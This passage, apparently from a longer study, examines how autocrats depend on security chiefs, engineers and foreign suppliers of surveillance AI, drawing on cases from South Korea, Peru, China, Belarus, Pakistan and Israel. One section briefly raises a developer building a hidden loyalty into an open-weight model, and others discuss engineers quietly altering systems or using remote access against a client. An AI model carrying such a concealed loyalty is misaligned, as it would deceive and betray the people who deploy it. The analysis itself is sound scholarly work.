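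This claim comes from Bazhanov's memoir, and as a defector he had good reason to blacken Stalin. He was in a position to see Stalin listening, as he says he did, but he would have had to hear of the execution order from someone else or infer it. If the story is true, the technician was dangerous because he knew about the station, and he had no leverage because Stalin no longer needed him. A 1920s telephone tap would have needed repairs, but another electrician could probably have made them. The people who maintain a machine-learning system would be harder to replace.

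Technicians in the later cases also suffered when their superiors fell out. When Bo discovered that Wang had also wiretapped him and his wife, he detained Wang's wiretapping specialist, a district police chief named Wang Pengfei. In Peru, McMillan and Zoido mention a 1997 television report that the intelligence service had tortured agents for talking to the press. Both cases suggest that a superior who fears what his staff know may turn to violence before offering higher pay.

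Subordinates may also take part in a betrayal without knowing it. Yoo Seok-sul, a guard at the compound where Kim shot Park, told the BBC that an officer asked him after the gunfire to bury two guns, some bullets and a pair of shoes in the garden. He did it without asking who was dead, and a military court sentenced him to three years in prison. An engineer whose superior tells him to delete a log or switch off a camera for an hour might be in the same position. A conspirator with authority over such engineers could use their access without winning their loyalty.

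A prominent expert can be less vulnerable. Ansfield and Johnson report that Bo and Wang enlisted Fang Binxing, a university president whom many call the father of China's internet censorship system. He advised the city on a police information centre, and his university made Wang a visiting professor. Fang also worked for the central state, so he had less reason to fear a local leader than Wang's own specialist did.

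### Rival forces and the record of coups

Park had both an intelligence agency and a powerful bodyguard, and their chiefs hated each other. Rulers often encourage such rivalries. Sheena Greitens argues in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) that a ruler cannot design his security services to guard fully against both coups and popular uprisings. If he fears a coup more, he splits them into competing agencies and fills them with a narrow group he trusts. If he fears an uprising more, he does better with a unified service that recruits widely, because its officers share what they learn and know the people they are watching. Greitens, whose main cases are Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea, also finds that divided and exclusive services tend to be more violent, partly because they are worse at identifying the ruler's opponents.

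Surveillance software could ease this choice a little, because a camera network can recognise people in a district where the police have no friends. But combining every database in one system brings a ruler closer to the unified service, even if he fears a coup most.

Rival security forces do seem to help a ruler once a coup has begun. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin studies security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. She finds that coup attempts are more likely to fail where the ruler has armed forces outside the army's chain of command, because some of them will resist the coup. But creating such a force raises the risk of an attempt in the following year, since army officers resent losing resources and status. Resistance can also turn a quick coup into a long fight.

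In Seoul, the army acted as the rival force and stopped Kim, the intelligence chief, from exploiting his murder of Park. Armed rivals make it harder for one service to take over the state, but they may do little to prevent a killing at close range, and the feud between Kim and Cha probably made this one more likely.

De Bruin's evidence is about armed units, so it does not show whether a second surveillance agency would catch the first one misusing its files. The Chongqing affair is one hint that it might, since Beijing's own devices reportedly detected the tap on Hu's call. A ruler who wanted the same protection against his engineers would need equally skilled, independent engineers to inspect their work.

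It is hard to say how often coups come from security services rather than the army. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), listed 457 attempts, of which about half succeeded. They included attempts by the military and by other elites inside the state, but did not separate police chiefs' coups from generals'. Some cases would be hard to classify. Ben Ali, for example, was an army general, a former police chief and the prime minister.

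The famous cases are an even worse guide to how often security chiefs turn on their rulers, because loyal chiefs get less attention. Kim has been the subject of at least two films, for example, while chiefs who serve loyally until they retire seldom get one. Suppose that ten of 200 chiefs turn openly on their rulers, and that historians write at length about all ten but only ten of the other 190. Half of the chiefs that a reader has heard of will then be traitors, although the true share is 5 per cent.

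The record also omits hidden disloyalty. If nobody had leaked the Kouri tape, Montesinos might be remembered as a faithful adviser, and few people would know what protected him. Some of the 190 apparently loyal chiefs may have kept their posts in the same way. So the cases probably overstate how often security chiefs attack their rulers and understate how often they quietly use what they know. Engineers without troops would be more likely to use what they know than to attack.

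### Data without armed men

None of these men took power with information alone. Chun and Ben Ali became rulers, but Chun had troops, and Ben Ali had the National Guard and a constitutional claim. Montesinos and Wang helped bring down their patrons and then went to prison. An engineer with a stolen archive might expect a similar outcome. That should discourage anyone who hopes to profit, but it would not stop someone who acts out of anger or conviction, or who believes, as Wang did, that he is already in danger.

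He would also need somebody able to act on what he revealed. The Kouri tape reached an opposition congressman, a television station, and finally a public that could still put pressure on the government. Wang's evidence reached party leaders who could remove Bo. A national ruler with no superior, a censored press and a frightened public would have less to fear from a leak inside the country, unless it reached the generals. Recordings of the ruler's private remarks about them might matter more than proof of corruption that everyone already suspects.

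Unlike most technicians, a security chief knows what his information means. Wang, for example, understood at once why Gu's account was valuable. An engineer may have access to millions of recordings without knowing which few could split the leadership. But the search tools he maintains for the police would help him find them, and one more query might go unnoticed.

Montesinos's accounts suggest how much such a person's silence might cost. He secured a majority in Congress for less than 300,000 dollars a month, while the most popular television channel alone received 1.5 million. Channel owners were richer than congressmen, so it took more to tempt them, but McMillan and Zoido also point to bargaining power. Fujimori's party needed ten more votes, and Montesinos could choose among 69 opposition members. He bought twelve defectors, two more than he needed, so that no single one could demand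 more money by threatening his majority. But he had to buy every television channel that mattered, because any one of them could broadcast the truth.

Engineers are like the congressmen when a ruler needs only enough of them to keep a system running, but an engineer who can copy the archive alone is more like a television channel. The ruler may also misjudge who can harm him. Montesinos never bribed Channel N, which had only tens of thousands of viewers, and it was the first to air the Kouri tape.

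## Evidence from deployed systems on whether AI replaces police and soldiers

Montesinos needed people to watch his screens and listen to his tapes. Software can now do much of that work. The best evidence on how many people it has replaced comes from China, where local police forces leave detailed records of their purchases and hiring.

### Fewer recruits for the Chinese police

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether face recognition helps Chinese local governments prevent unrest. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from the country's 7,837 makers of face-recognition software, and found 28,023 purchases by police and other security agencies. One contract, for a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people. They measured unrest using GDELT, a database compiled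 automatically from news reports, which recorded 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020.

Unrest leads the police to buy face recognition software, so Beraja and colleagues couldn't measure the software's effect by comparing places with more and less of it. Purchases rose in the quarter after an outbreak, with only a small increase beforehand. Troubled cities would therefore own more of the software, which might then appear to cause the unrest. The researchers instead used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day and which officials don't control. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures and their combinations for the conditions that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether people were also protesting elsewhere in China. The researchers then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures (the level of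 government below the province) whose police already had more face recognition.

An increase of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in the amount of software cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, so weather that would normally bring four extra incidents brought about three. Where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras without the software made no difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology.

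Unlike the weather, the software purchases were not random, so police forces that buy more software may also be better at preventing protests in other ways. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

Their finding on staffing bears more directly on the ruler's dependence on armed men. The average prefecture hired 59 police a year. One standard deviation more AI contracts, as police departments bought more face recognition, was associated with about six fewer hires the following year and a rise of almost five percentage points in the share of new recruits given desk jobs. Software may replace some patrols, but somebody still has to analyse its output.

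A drop of six recruits is small, and the evidence for it is weak because it is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. The researchers also did not use the weather to isolate cause and effect for this estimate. A force that hires 53 people instead of 59 may still be growing if fewer than 53 leave. The figures cover police departments, not the army. They suggest that AI slowed the recruitment of patrol officers in one country, but they do not show that a ruler can do without those officers.

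### Work that nobody could have done by hand

Censorship is the clearest case of software doing a job that people used to do. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how human reviewers in China once found and deleted sensitive posts, until the volume became unmanageable. By 2023 the country had 1.05 billion internet users. If each wrote one message a day and a censor could check 5,000 a day, reading everything would take 210,000 censors working every day. Platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin now use AI to scan text, pictures and video, and it can block a post before anyone sees it.

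But most of those 210,000 censors never existed, so the software has mainly added censorship that no government would have paid people to do. Some human censors also remain. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that Chinese rules on generative AI require human review of politically sensitive functions.

Police work is changing in a similar way. The University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas* reports that a Chinese unit called the Kunpeng AI Police Team runs hundreds of models for detecting fraud, preventing crime and investigating cases. These are mostly tasks for detectives and analysts. Other countries are adopting such tools too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) reports that the average country's score for digital repression (surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation) rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. It attributes much of the rise to AI,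 which lets security forces search messages, bank records and drone footage faster than they could by hand. However, the score does not measure how many people governments employ to do this work.

### How many police an alert needs

Software that looks for unknown opponents can create work for the police as well as save it, because it raises false alarms that officials can reduce only by missing more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

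The threshold for flagging someone determines how many officers the regime needs. Suppose a system scans a city of ten million every month, and one resident in 10,000 is a real threat. Checking each person it flags takes half a day, so an officer working twenty days a month can check forty. The error rates below are invented, but they show how quickly the workload changes.

| Threshold | Threats flagged | Threats missed | Innocent people flagged | Officers needed |
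|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 10 | 100,000 | 2,500 |
| Middle | 900 | 100 | 10,000 | 270 |
| High | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 40 |

A ruler who wants to catch nearly all his opponents needs 2,500 officers just to follow up the alerts. If he uses only 40 officers, he misses two in five opponents.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI will not solve this, because real opponents are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials feed the system misleading data. The first reason is the weakest. The rarity of real opponents guarantees many false alarms only if the error rate stays near 1 per cent, and it may not. Suppose a second AI model checked the files of everyone flagged at the low threshold and cleared 95 per cent of the innocent people without clearing any real threats. The police would then need about 150 officers instead of 2,500. This works only if the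 two models make different mistakes. If both were trained on the same censored messages, they would probably flag the same innocent people and miss the same dissidents.

The dilemma is also much milder when the police already know whom they want. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone whose picture is on file, which is what the Moscow Metro's system does. So software can replace officers who check faces against a wanted list at a station gate more easily than it can replace an informer who hears that a quiet neighbour has started to organise.

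Who sets the threshold matters because each kind of error harms different people. Chinese local officials answer to Beijing for any mass protest in their area, so they have reason to set the threshold low and let the police and the public deal with the false alarms. When this provokes a backlash, Beijing loosens the controls, which Anastasopoulos and Lian call "threshold whiplash". The central government also tries to keep track of algorithm settings. Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required large platforms to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion and to update the filing when they change them, but the register does not cover police risk scores.

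### Seeing is not enforcing

Even with perfect alerts, a ruler still needs obedient henchmen to make arrests. Lian calls this the last-mile problem, after the delivery business, where the final stretch to the customer's door is often the hardest to automate. He expects the costs to autocrats to rise in unexpected ways.

Better surveillance could increase the need for police by revealing more disobedience than they can punish. After the protests of 2022, Iran installed AI-equipped street cameras to catch women who broke the law on covering their hair. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women continued to defy the law in public. If a government can punish most of the 500 offences it sees each day and cameras then show it 50,000, it has to find many more enforcers or let people see that it is ignoring offences.

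In January 2026 millions of Iranians joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since 1979. The state's AI surveillance cameras did not prevent or end the protests. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. This is the strongest evidence so far for the last-mile argument, because a state with AI surveillance still depended on thousands of people willing to shoot. The use of foreigners also suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the regime did not want to rely on Iranians alone.

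Feldstein and Joshi credit young protesters with smartphones for driving Bangladesh's leader from office in 2024. She fled after the army reportedly decided not to fire on people who were defying a curfew.

In China's much smaller protests of November 2022, a surveillance system designed to pick out individuals struggled to contain a mass response, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave software no forbidden words to detect. The government eased its Covid restrictions on 7 December, and the authorities detained or pressured some protesters. Surveillance may have been more useful for finding people afterwards, when officers could visit them one at a time.

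These cases fit the findings in *AI-tocracy* if AI mostly affects routine policing. Suppose a regime faces forty local protests a year that each need 200 police, and once in a generation an uprising that needs 50,000 soldiers. If software prevents ten of the local protests, the police have a quarter less of this work. The ruler still needs the 50,000 soldiers because he doesn't know when the uprising will come. Software might make an uprising less likely, but cutting the army on that assumption would be very risky. If he keeps the army, he still faces the danger of a coup.

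### Armed machines in the street

Armed robots and drones could change this, but in the best-known cases where police have used them, people still controlled the machines and chose the targets. In 2016 police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers. In 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on protesting farmers. Both operations also involved large numbers of ordinary police.

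Neither case comes from an autocracy, and autocracies are less likely to publish details of what they use. But the Iranian government had strong reason to use autonomous weapons in January 2026 if it had them and trusted them, and accounts of the crackdown describe armed men. For now, drones in domestic policing seem to serve mainly as cameras, so they can replace an officer watching from a rooftop but not the officers facing the crowd.

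### Watching the regime's own officials

If a ruler can't replace his subordinates, he can still use AI to watch them. A smaller share of alerts will be false than when he watches the public, because corrupt officials are much less rare than dissidents. Suppose 200 of 10,000 officials take bribes, and a system correctly classifies 99 per cent of both the honest and the corrupt. It will flag 198 bribe-takers and 98 honest officials, so about two in three alerts will be correct. Officials also leave more records, since a bribe may turn up as a house or a car, while a dissident's opinions may never appear in any database.

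Zero Trust, the Chinese anti-corruption system that local governments began to withdraw in 2019, shows that AI monitoring of officials can work. Chen's South China Morning Post article, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, reported that the system caught roughly 8,700 officials in the 30 counties and cities to which the authorities had restricted it. Those places are a small part of a state with more than 50 million people on its payroll. Chen also found that most of those caught kept their jobs and that three places in Hunan province had already switched the system off.

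Local leaders may have feared that the system would expose them too, and they could get rid of it because they controlled whether it ran. A ruler who wants to watch his subordinates therefore needs monitoring they don't control, so he has to trust whoever does control it.

China kept using AI against corrupt officials after Zero Trust was withdrawn. Xi Jinping called in January 2025 for more tools against corruption, and the authorities later issued guidelines for using AI to find rigged bids for public contracts. According to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, investigators in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, a state asset manager, after AI flagged several tenders, and found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan in bribes. The account comes from state television, which was unlikely to feature false alarms. Local officials may find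 software that checks tenders harder to remove than Zero Trust, because it threatens fewer officials and has the national leadership's backing.

In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa expects monitoring of this kind to threaten not only corruption but also civil servants' ability to resist abuses of power. She argues that they can resist because politicians can't fully observe what they do or think. AI lets leaders observe more by combining records once held in separate systems, which helps them identify and punish supposedly disloyal officials on a large scale. Nagawa draws on cases from both democracies and autocracies, and wants new legal protection for civil servants.

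Her argument is most convincing for resistance that leaves a trace, such as copying a file for a journalist or approving far fewer arrests than colleagues do. It is less convincing for an official who does everything a little slowly, because software would have to distinguish his reluctance from overwork. If it couldn't, managers would punish tired officials along with rebellious ones. Zero Trust also gives reason to doubt that quiet refusal will end, since local officials successfully resisted the system that was monitoring them.

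Rulers can monitor the police in the same way. Chen mentions a cloud system in Guizhou province that tracks every policeman's movements. This should make it harder for an officer to skip a patrol or meet a plotter unnoticed. In an uprising, commanders could use it to see which units had stayed in barracks, but they would still need other units to force them out, and might not have enough if most of the police refused at once.

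### Which jobs have gone

The table shows the division of labour in the systems described here. Most of the evidence is from China, and other autocracies may have automated less.

| Job | Done by software | Still done by people |
|---|---|---|
| Censoring posts | Scanning and much of the blocking | Setting the rules, reviewing sensitive cases |
| Spotting known suspects | Matching faces to a file | Stopping and arresting them |
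| Patrolling | Some of the watching | Most of the rest, with somewhat fewer recruits |
| Finding unknown opponents | Producing a list of suspects | Checking it, which can take more staff than before |
| Checking on officials and police | Comparing records, tracking movements | Investigating and punishing |
| Putting down an uprising | Identifying some participants | Nearly all of it |

Software has replaced people mainly in routine watching and reading. It supervises officials and police officers, who still do their old jobs, and it has barely affected the work of soldiers. This does little for a ruler who fears a coup, because censors and patrol officers were never the people most likely to overthrow him. Any gain has come from fewer protests growing large enough for him to need the army. The police have also hired proportionally more desk staff, who command no troops but can decide which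 alerts their superiors see.

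## Foreign suppliers and what they can withhold

Most governments that want surveillance software buy it, often from a foreign company. They may then need that company to repair it, update it or let them keep using it. The company can't overthrow a ruler by force, as soldiers can, but it may be able to switch off part of the ruler's enforcement system, or its own government may order it to.

### Who sells surveillance AI to whom

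*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI, mainly face recognition, from 2008 to 2021. Sellers in 36 countries supplied buyers in 136. China had the most export deals, with 250, and the United States followed with 215, but together they accounted for less than 30% of the total.

American companies sold mostly to established democracies, while Chinese companies sold about equally to established democracies and other regimes. Among the 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 deals, of which 2.2 were with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones. Nearly two thirds of its deals were with sellers from elsewhere. In principle, a ruler who falls out with one supplier could turn to many others.

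An autocrat may not have time to choose carefully, though. Autocracies and weak democracies tended to buy Chinese surveillance AI in the same year as unrest at home. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a purchase rose by about 7 percentage points, or by nearly 10 after adjusting for each country's trend and total trade. The estimate is imprecise, but the researchers found no such rise before the unrest and no similar pattern in purchases from the United States. A government that buys during a crisis is in a weak position to demand terms that would protect it from a later cut-off.

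Of the 21 countries that bought a lot of Chinese software during unrest, one later became a democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about one time in nine. The heavy buyers were also buying more Chinese weapons, so the software may have been only part of a wider crackdown.

The figures count deals of any size, include sales to private buyers, and stop in 2021. Since then, according to Feldstein and Joshi, advanced models have become cheap enough to run that poorer states can afford these tools. Beraja and colleagues found that countries without their own AI investment bought more from China. Those countries would presumably find it hardest to replace a supplier with local engineers.

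### What a supplier can stop

A supplier has more power over something it provides every day than over something it has already delivered. The table lists what a client could lose. The last two columns are rough judgements, because few of these measures have a long record.

| What the supplier controls | What the client could lose | How soon it would hurt | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
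| Licence | Permission to use the product, and sometimes the ability | At once if the product checks an expiry date, otherwise perhaps never | A reseller or a rival vendor |
| Updates and support | Repairs, and the ability to handle new phones and apps | Months or years | Its own engineers |
| Cloud access | Rented computing, rented models, stored data | At once | Another provider or its own data centre |
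| Chips | Expansion and replacements | Years | Smuggling or less advanced chips |
| Spare parts | Repairs to cameras, servers and cables | When something breaks | Other makers, or parts from idle machines |
| Remote access | Secrecy, and certainty that nobody has altered the system | Whenever the supplier uses it | Closing the connection and losing the support |

A halt in foreign chip sales is a serious threat to a ruler, but not an urgent one. If he owns 10,000 processors and 4 per cent fail each year, he will still have about 8,500 after four years. He can keep running facial recognition on his existing cameras, but he can't cover more cities or run larger models.

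The supplier's own government can order any of these measures. It may do so because of a trade dispute or a war that has nothing to do with the client, so a ruler can lose a service without quarrelling with the supplier.

### Equipment that went on working

In August 2020 Belarusians protested against the disputed re-election of President Alexander Lukashenko, and for several days a state-run internet agency used equipment from Sandvine to block social media, messaging apps and foreign news sites. Sandvine, a company founded in Canada, makes products that sort and filter internet traffic. Ryan Gallagher of Bloomberg reported that its executives at first defended the deal. "We don't want to play world police," the chief technology officer told staff. In September the company announced that it had found custom code in its products that blocked the flow of information, and it ended the licence,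 updates and technical help. A spokesman admitted that the equipment would still work in the short term.

Sandvine then demanded its equipment back (Sandvine 2020), but it had no way to collect machines from a state data centre in Minsk. The government was still using them to block websites after Sandvine revoked the licence, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Censorship tech company Sandvine's human rights commitments are too little too late*. The custom code suggests that Belarus, or a contractor, had people who could alter the product, and who could probably also keep it running for a while. Lukashenko needed the blocks during the protests, and losing updates does little harm within a few weeks.

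Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells devices that break into locked phones and copy their contents. It regularly supplied Belarus. Belsat's *Israeli company to stop selling cell phone hacking tech* (2021) reports 17 tenders there between 2013 and 2019, for licence updates, technical support and connecting cables as well as the devices. In March 2021, after a lawsuit over its sales to Russian investigators, Cellebrite stopped supplying both Belarus and Russia.

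Three months later Russian authorities used a Cellebrite device on the iPhone of Andrey Pivovarov, an opposition activist they had taken off a plane in St Petersburg. Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* found traces of the device on the phone, and a report by the Russian interior ministry's experts named the product. The experts had searched the phone for the names of other opposition figures, but they could not get into Pivovarov's encrypted MacBook. Yaron (2022), in *Russia still using Israeli tech to hack detainees’ cellphones*, found from investigators' documents that they were still using Cellebrite tools more than a year after the company left.

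Cellebrite designed its devices to work offline, which made them hard to disable from a distance. The company claimed in its licence agreement that it could disable them remotely, but Citizen Lab cites earlier reports that this feature was missing or didn't work. Cellebrite's chief marketing officer, Gee, answered in *Response Requested* (2026) that old devices quickly become useless without support because they can't open modern phones.

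Both accounts may be right. Suppose a device can open nine phones in ten when support ends, and each year people replace a quarter of the phones it can open with models it can't. It will open about two thirds of phones after one year, half after two and a fifth after five. The device would eventually become useless, but the police would have several years to find another. They might also copy it. In 2015 Cellebrite alleged that a Russian company, Oxygen Software, had obtained one of its systems without permission and worked out how it unlocked certain phones, though Cellebrite didn't pursue the case.

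Other products would decay at different speeds. Software that blocks banned apps needs frequent updates because the makers of those apps keep finding ways past it. A face-recognition system that keeps using the same cameras and police photographs could probably run longer without updates.

### Resellers and rival vendors

Cellebrite is moving its customers to subscriptions and says its devices will stop working as soon as a licence runs out. That would give the company far more power over clients if it also controls who can renew.

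Serbia shows how a supplier's attempt to withhold its products can fail. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that the police and the intelligence agency had used Cellebrite devices on the phones of journalists and activists. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) reports that the company investigated and announced on 25 February that it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products. The interior ministry still renewed its licences in April. SHARE Foundation's *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia*, citing Radio Free Europe, reports that the ministry bought more than 30 of these licences from a Belgrade reseller under a four-year contract signed in 2022.

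The reseller may have made the sale with or without Cellebrite's knowledge. Cellebrite had not named the customers it was cutting off, so it may never have meant to include every police unit. Citizen Lab notes reports that the Hong Kong authorities kept getting devices and updates through resellers after Cellebrite had officially left. The company also reportedly sold to Venezuela while that government was under sanctions. A supplier's withdrawal may have little effect on a ruler who can find a willing middleman.

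An autocrat can also switch to a competitor. Pakistan installed a national internet filter in 2018 with Sandvine's technology. Sandvine left in 2023 as criticism of its work there grew, and the Chinese company Geedge Networks replaced it the same year. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025) reports that Geedge apparently used equipment Sandvine had left behind. Sandvine, by then renamed AppLogic Networks, replied that any such hardware was ordinary equipment anyone could buy.

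Pakistan ended up with a stronger filter, which is better at detecting and blocking the tools people use to get around censorship. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traces other parts of the new system to an American company, Niagara Networks, and to Thales of France. Pakistan's separate phone-tapping system uses technology from a German company, Utimaco, supplied through the Emirates, so Sandvine's departure didn't affect it. Buying different layers from different countries limits the damage any one supplier can do, but it also means more outsiders know how the state watches its people.

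Washington then forced Sandvine to leave many more countries. In February 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, put the company on its Entity List, so American firms needed a licence to supply it. Access Now's *Proceed with caution* describes how investors pushed through changes in Sandvine's ownership and board. The company promised to leave 56 non-democratic countries, including Egypt, and had left 32 of them when the Bureau took it off the list in October.

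The rulers of those countries lost a supplier because the United States put pressure on Sandvine, a Canadian company. They could not have kept it by paying more, since Sandvine stood to lose its American suppliers and investors. But judging by Pakistan's experience, some will have found a replacement quickly, and it may be less sensitive to Western opinion.

No supplier in these cases used its position to demand something from the ruler, as the Praetorian Guard did. The companies gave up the business after rights groups, journalists, investors and foreign governments pressured them, and they did so selectively. Citizen Lab has confirmed abuses with Cellebrite's tools in Jordan and Kenya, where the company doesn't appear to have cancelled its contracts.

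### Services that can stop at once

A cloud provider can cut off a client remotely. In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Some of Microsoft's staff were already protesting against its work for the Israeli military. In September the company disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that the unit used. Israel is a democracy, but Microsoft could do the same to an autocrat's secret police.

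The unit had about seven weeks between the first article and Microsoft's decision. According to The Guardian, the unit moved its recordings within days of the article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. It lost a provider but apparently kept its archive. A client with no warning of a cut-off might lose both, at least until he could negotiate the return of his data.

Anthropic's customers had no such warning in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the company's two most advanced models. Gunitsky writes that Anthropic responded by shutting the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Lawfare (October 2026) dates the order to 12 June, so the models were unavailable for more than two weeks.

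Nobody has reported that any autocrat's police depended on those two models. Customers could still use weaker ones, which would be good enough for sorting reports or searching messages. But a government that relied on the best models would have had to adapt within hours. If it had dismissed the clerks and analysts who used to do the job, it would have had nobody to take over the work.

Some clients try to use contracts to stop suppliers from withdrawing service. In 2021 Israel signed a $1.2 billion agreement, Project Nimbus, for Google and Amazon to build data centres in the country and provide cloud services to public bodies. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that the contract forbids the companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Under these terms Google couldn't withhold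 services from an Israeli agency as Microsoft did from Unit 8200. Documents leaked in 2025 also described a secret code the companies would use to alert Israel if a foreign authority ordered them to hand over Israeli data.

A clause of this kind mainly protects the client against protests by the company's staff or customers, because executives can refuse the protesters' demands on the grounds that a breach could cost the company a great deal of money. It offers much less protection against the company's home government. If Washington forbids a service, an American company that keeps providing it breaks American law, whatever it has promised abroad. The secret code suggests that Israel's negotiators were worried about this too, but the code can only warn the client that an order exists.

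An autocrat may also find it harder than Israel did to get such terms. Google and Amazon could expect Israel's courts to treat them reasonably, but a company that expects a ruler to seize its equipment or arrest its staff will want the freedom to leave.

### What Geedge could see and do

The suppliers discussed so far are ones that leave, but a company that stays could learn a great deal about its client and might quietly change what its system does. The best evidence comes from more than 100,000 internal documents of Geedge Networks. Investigators published their findings from these documents in September 2025. Fang Binxing, the censorship expert who had earlier advised Bo Xilai in Chongqing, founded the company in 2018.

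InterSecLab, a research group that analysed the leak, found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and a fifth it couldn't identify. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), the products can filter websites and apps, locate individual users, infect their devices with malware, attack websites and cut off the internet region by region. In Myanmar, where the army had seized power in 2021, Geedge helped the junta block 55 apps.

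The clients' systems relied on remote management by Geedge employees in China. Geedge also shared data on the clients' internet users with students at MesaLab, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. So people in Beijing could study the online behaviour of citizens in Kazakhstan or Pakistan, presumably including some officials and officers, since they use the same networks.

An employee with that access might be able to do what Gunitsky and Schneier fear from a ruler's own engineers. He could unblock an app on the day of a protest, or look up which generals had been calling each other. He would also be out of reach of the client's police. The documents show that Geedge had remote access, but the published findings include no case of Geedge using it against a client. A client without engineers who understood the product would have trouble detecting such misuse.

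Geedge has close ties to the Chinese state. Risky Business' *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* reports research showing that China uses Geedge's main device as one of three known filtering systems in its national firewall. Geedge would therefore find it hard to refuse if Beijing asked for a client's data. Most of these clients probably consider Beijing a safer partner than Washington, because Beijing doesn't object to censorship. They might feel differently in a border dispute with China, or if China came to prefer another leader.

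Geedge also reportedly used a Thales product to make its programs stop working when a client's subscription ended (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). Thales replied that Geedge's software doesn't need this product to function. If that is correct, a French ban on the product would weaken Geedge's control over its clients without stopping the censorship.

The leak itself did the clients some harm, because it showed journalists and activists which governments had bought the system, how it worked and who else had supplied parts. A ruler who buys from a vendor has to trust the security of the vendor's computers, which he cannot inspect.

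### Running a model without its maker's consent

If a ruler runs an open-weight model on his own machines, the developer can't see his data, revoke his licence remotely or switch the model off. But the developer may have built a hidden loyalty into the model before releasing it.

A ruler who uses open-weight models gives up little quality. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and the best American one by about six. Reading intercepted messages or sorting police reports doesn't require the best model, so a three-month lag would hardly matter for most of this work. A lag could matter more against capable opponents, as in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI (October 2026) put the gap at six to seven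 months.

China may restrict this route. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, and that later open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The ministry has said most AI technology will remain freely exportable. But the draft covers deployment abroad, so the rules could still affect a ruler who wants a Chinese company to install a restricted model in his own data centre.

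Suppliers can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, so the danger to a ruler who relies on open-weight models is that suppliers will stop releasing new ones. If Chinese companies stopped, his main alternative would be the best American open-weight model, which would initially leave him about six months behind instead of three. After that, the gap would depend on whether American companies kept releasing theirs. If he could get neither, he would be left with the models he had while everyone else's improved, including those his opponents use to write software or evade his censors.

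The autocrat still needs chips to run the model. He no longer depends on the foreign vendor, but he relies more on domestic engineers to maintain it. He might prefer this because he can watch, reward or arrest people who live in his country. But they may also know his rivals, while a technician in California or Hangzhou probably doesn't.

### Are foreign suppliers like foreign guards?

Rulers have long hired foreigners to protect them from their own people. The Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 the crown prince of Abu Dhabi paid half a billion dollars to the company of Erik Prince, an American security contractor, for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. Gunitsky calls foreign guards the oldest coup-proofing device. A foreign officer has no local following and no claim to the throne, so he would struggle to rule even if he killed the ruler. He also has little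 to gain from a revolution.

The same reasoning might apply to OpenAI and Oracle, which are to operate the UAE's new data centre. Neither company could govern the Emirates, and neither has a tribe or a regiment there. If the ruler mainly fears that whoever runs his systems will replace him, American companies are about as safe as anyone he could find.

But a foreign guard had reasons to be loyal besides his inability to rule. He lived in the ruler's country, on the ruler's pay, and could expect to lose his post and perhaps his life if the ruler fell. OpenAI and Oracle would lose only a customer, and perhaps not even that, because a new government would probably want the data centre to keep running. That puts them in the position of the competent subordinate in Zakharov's model.

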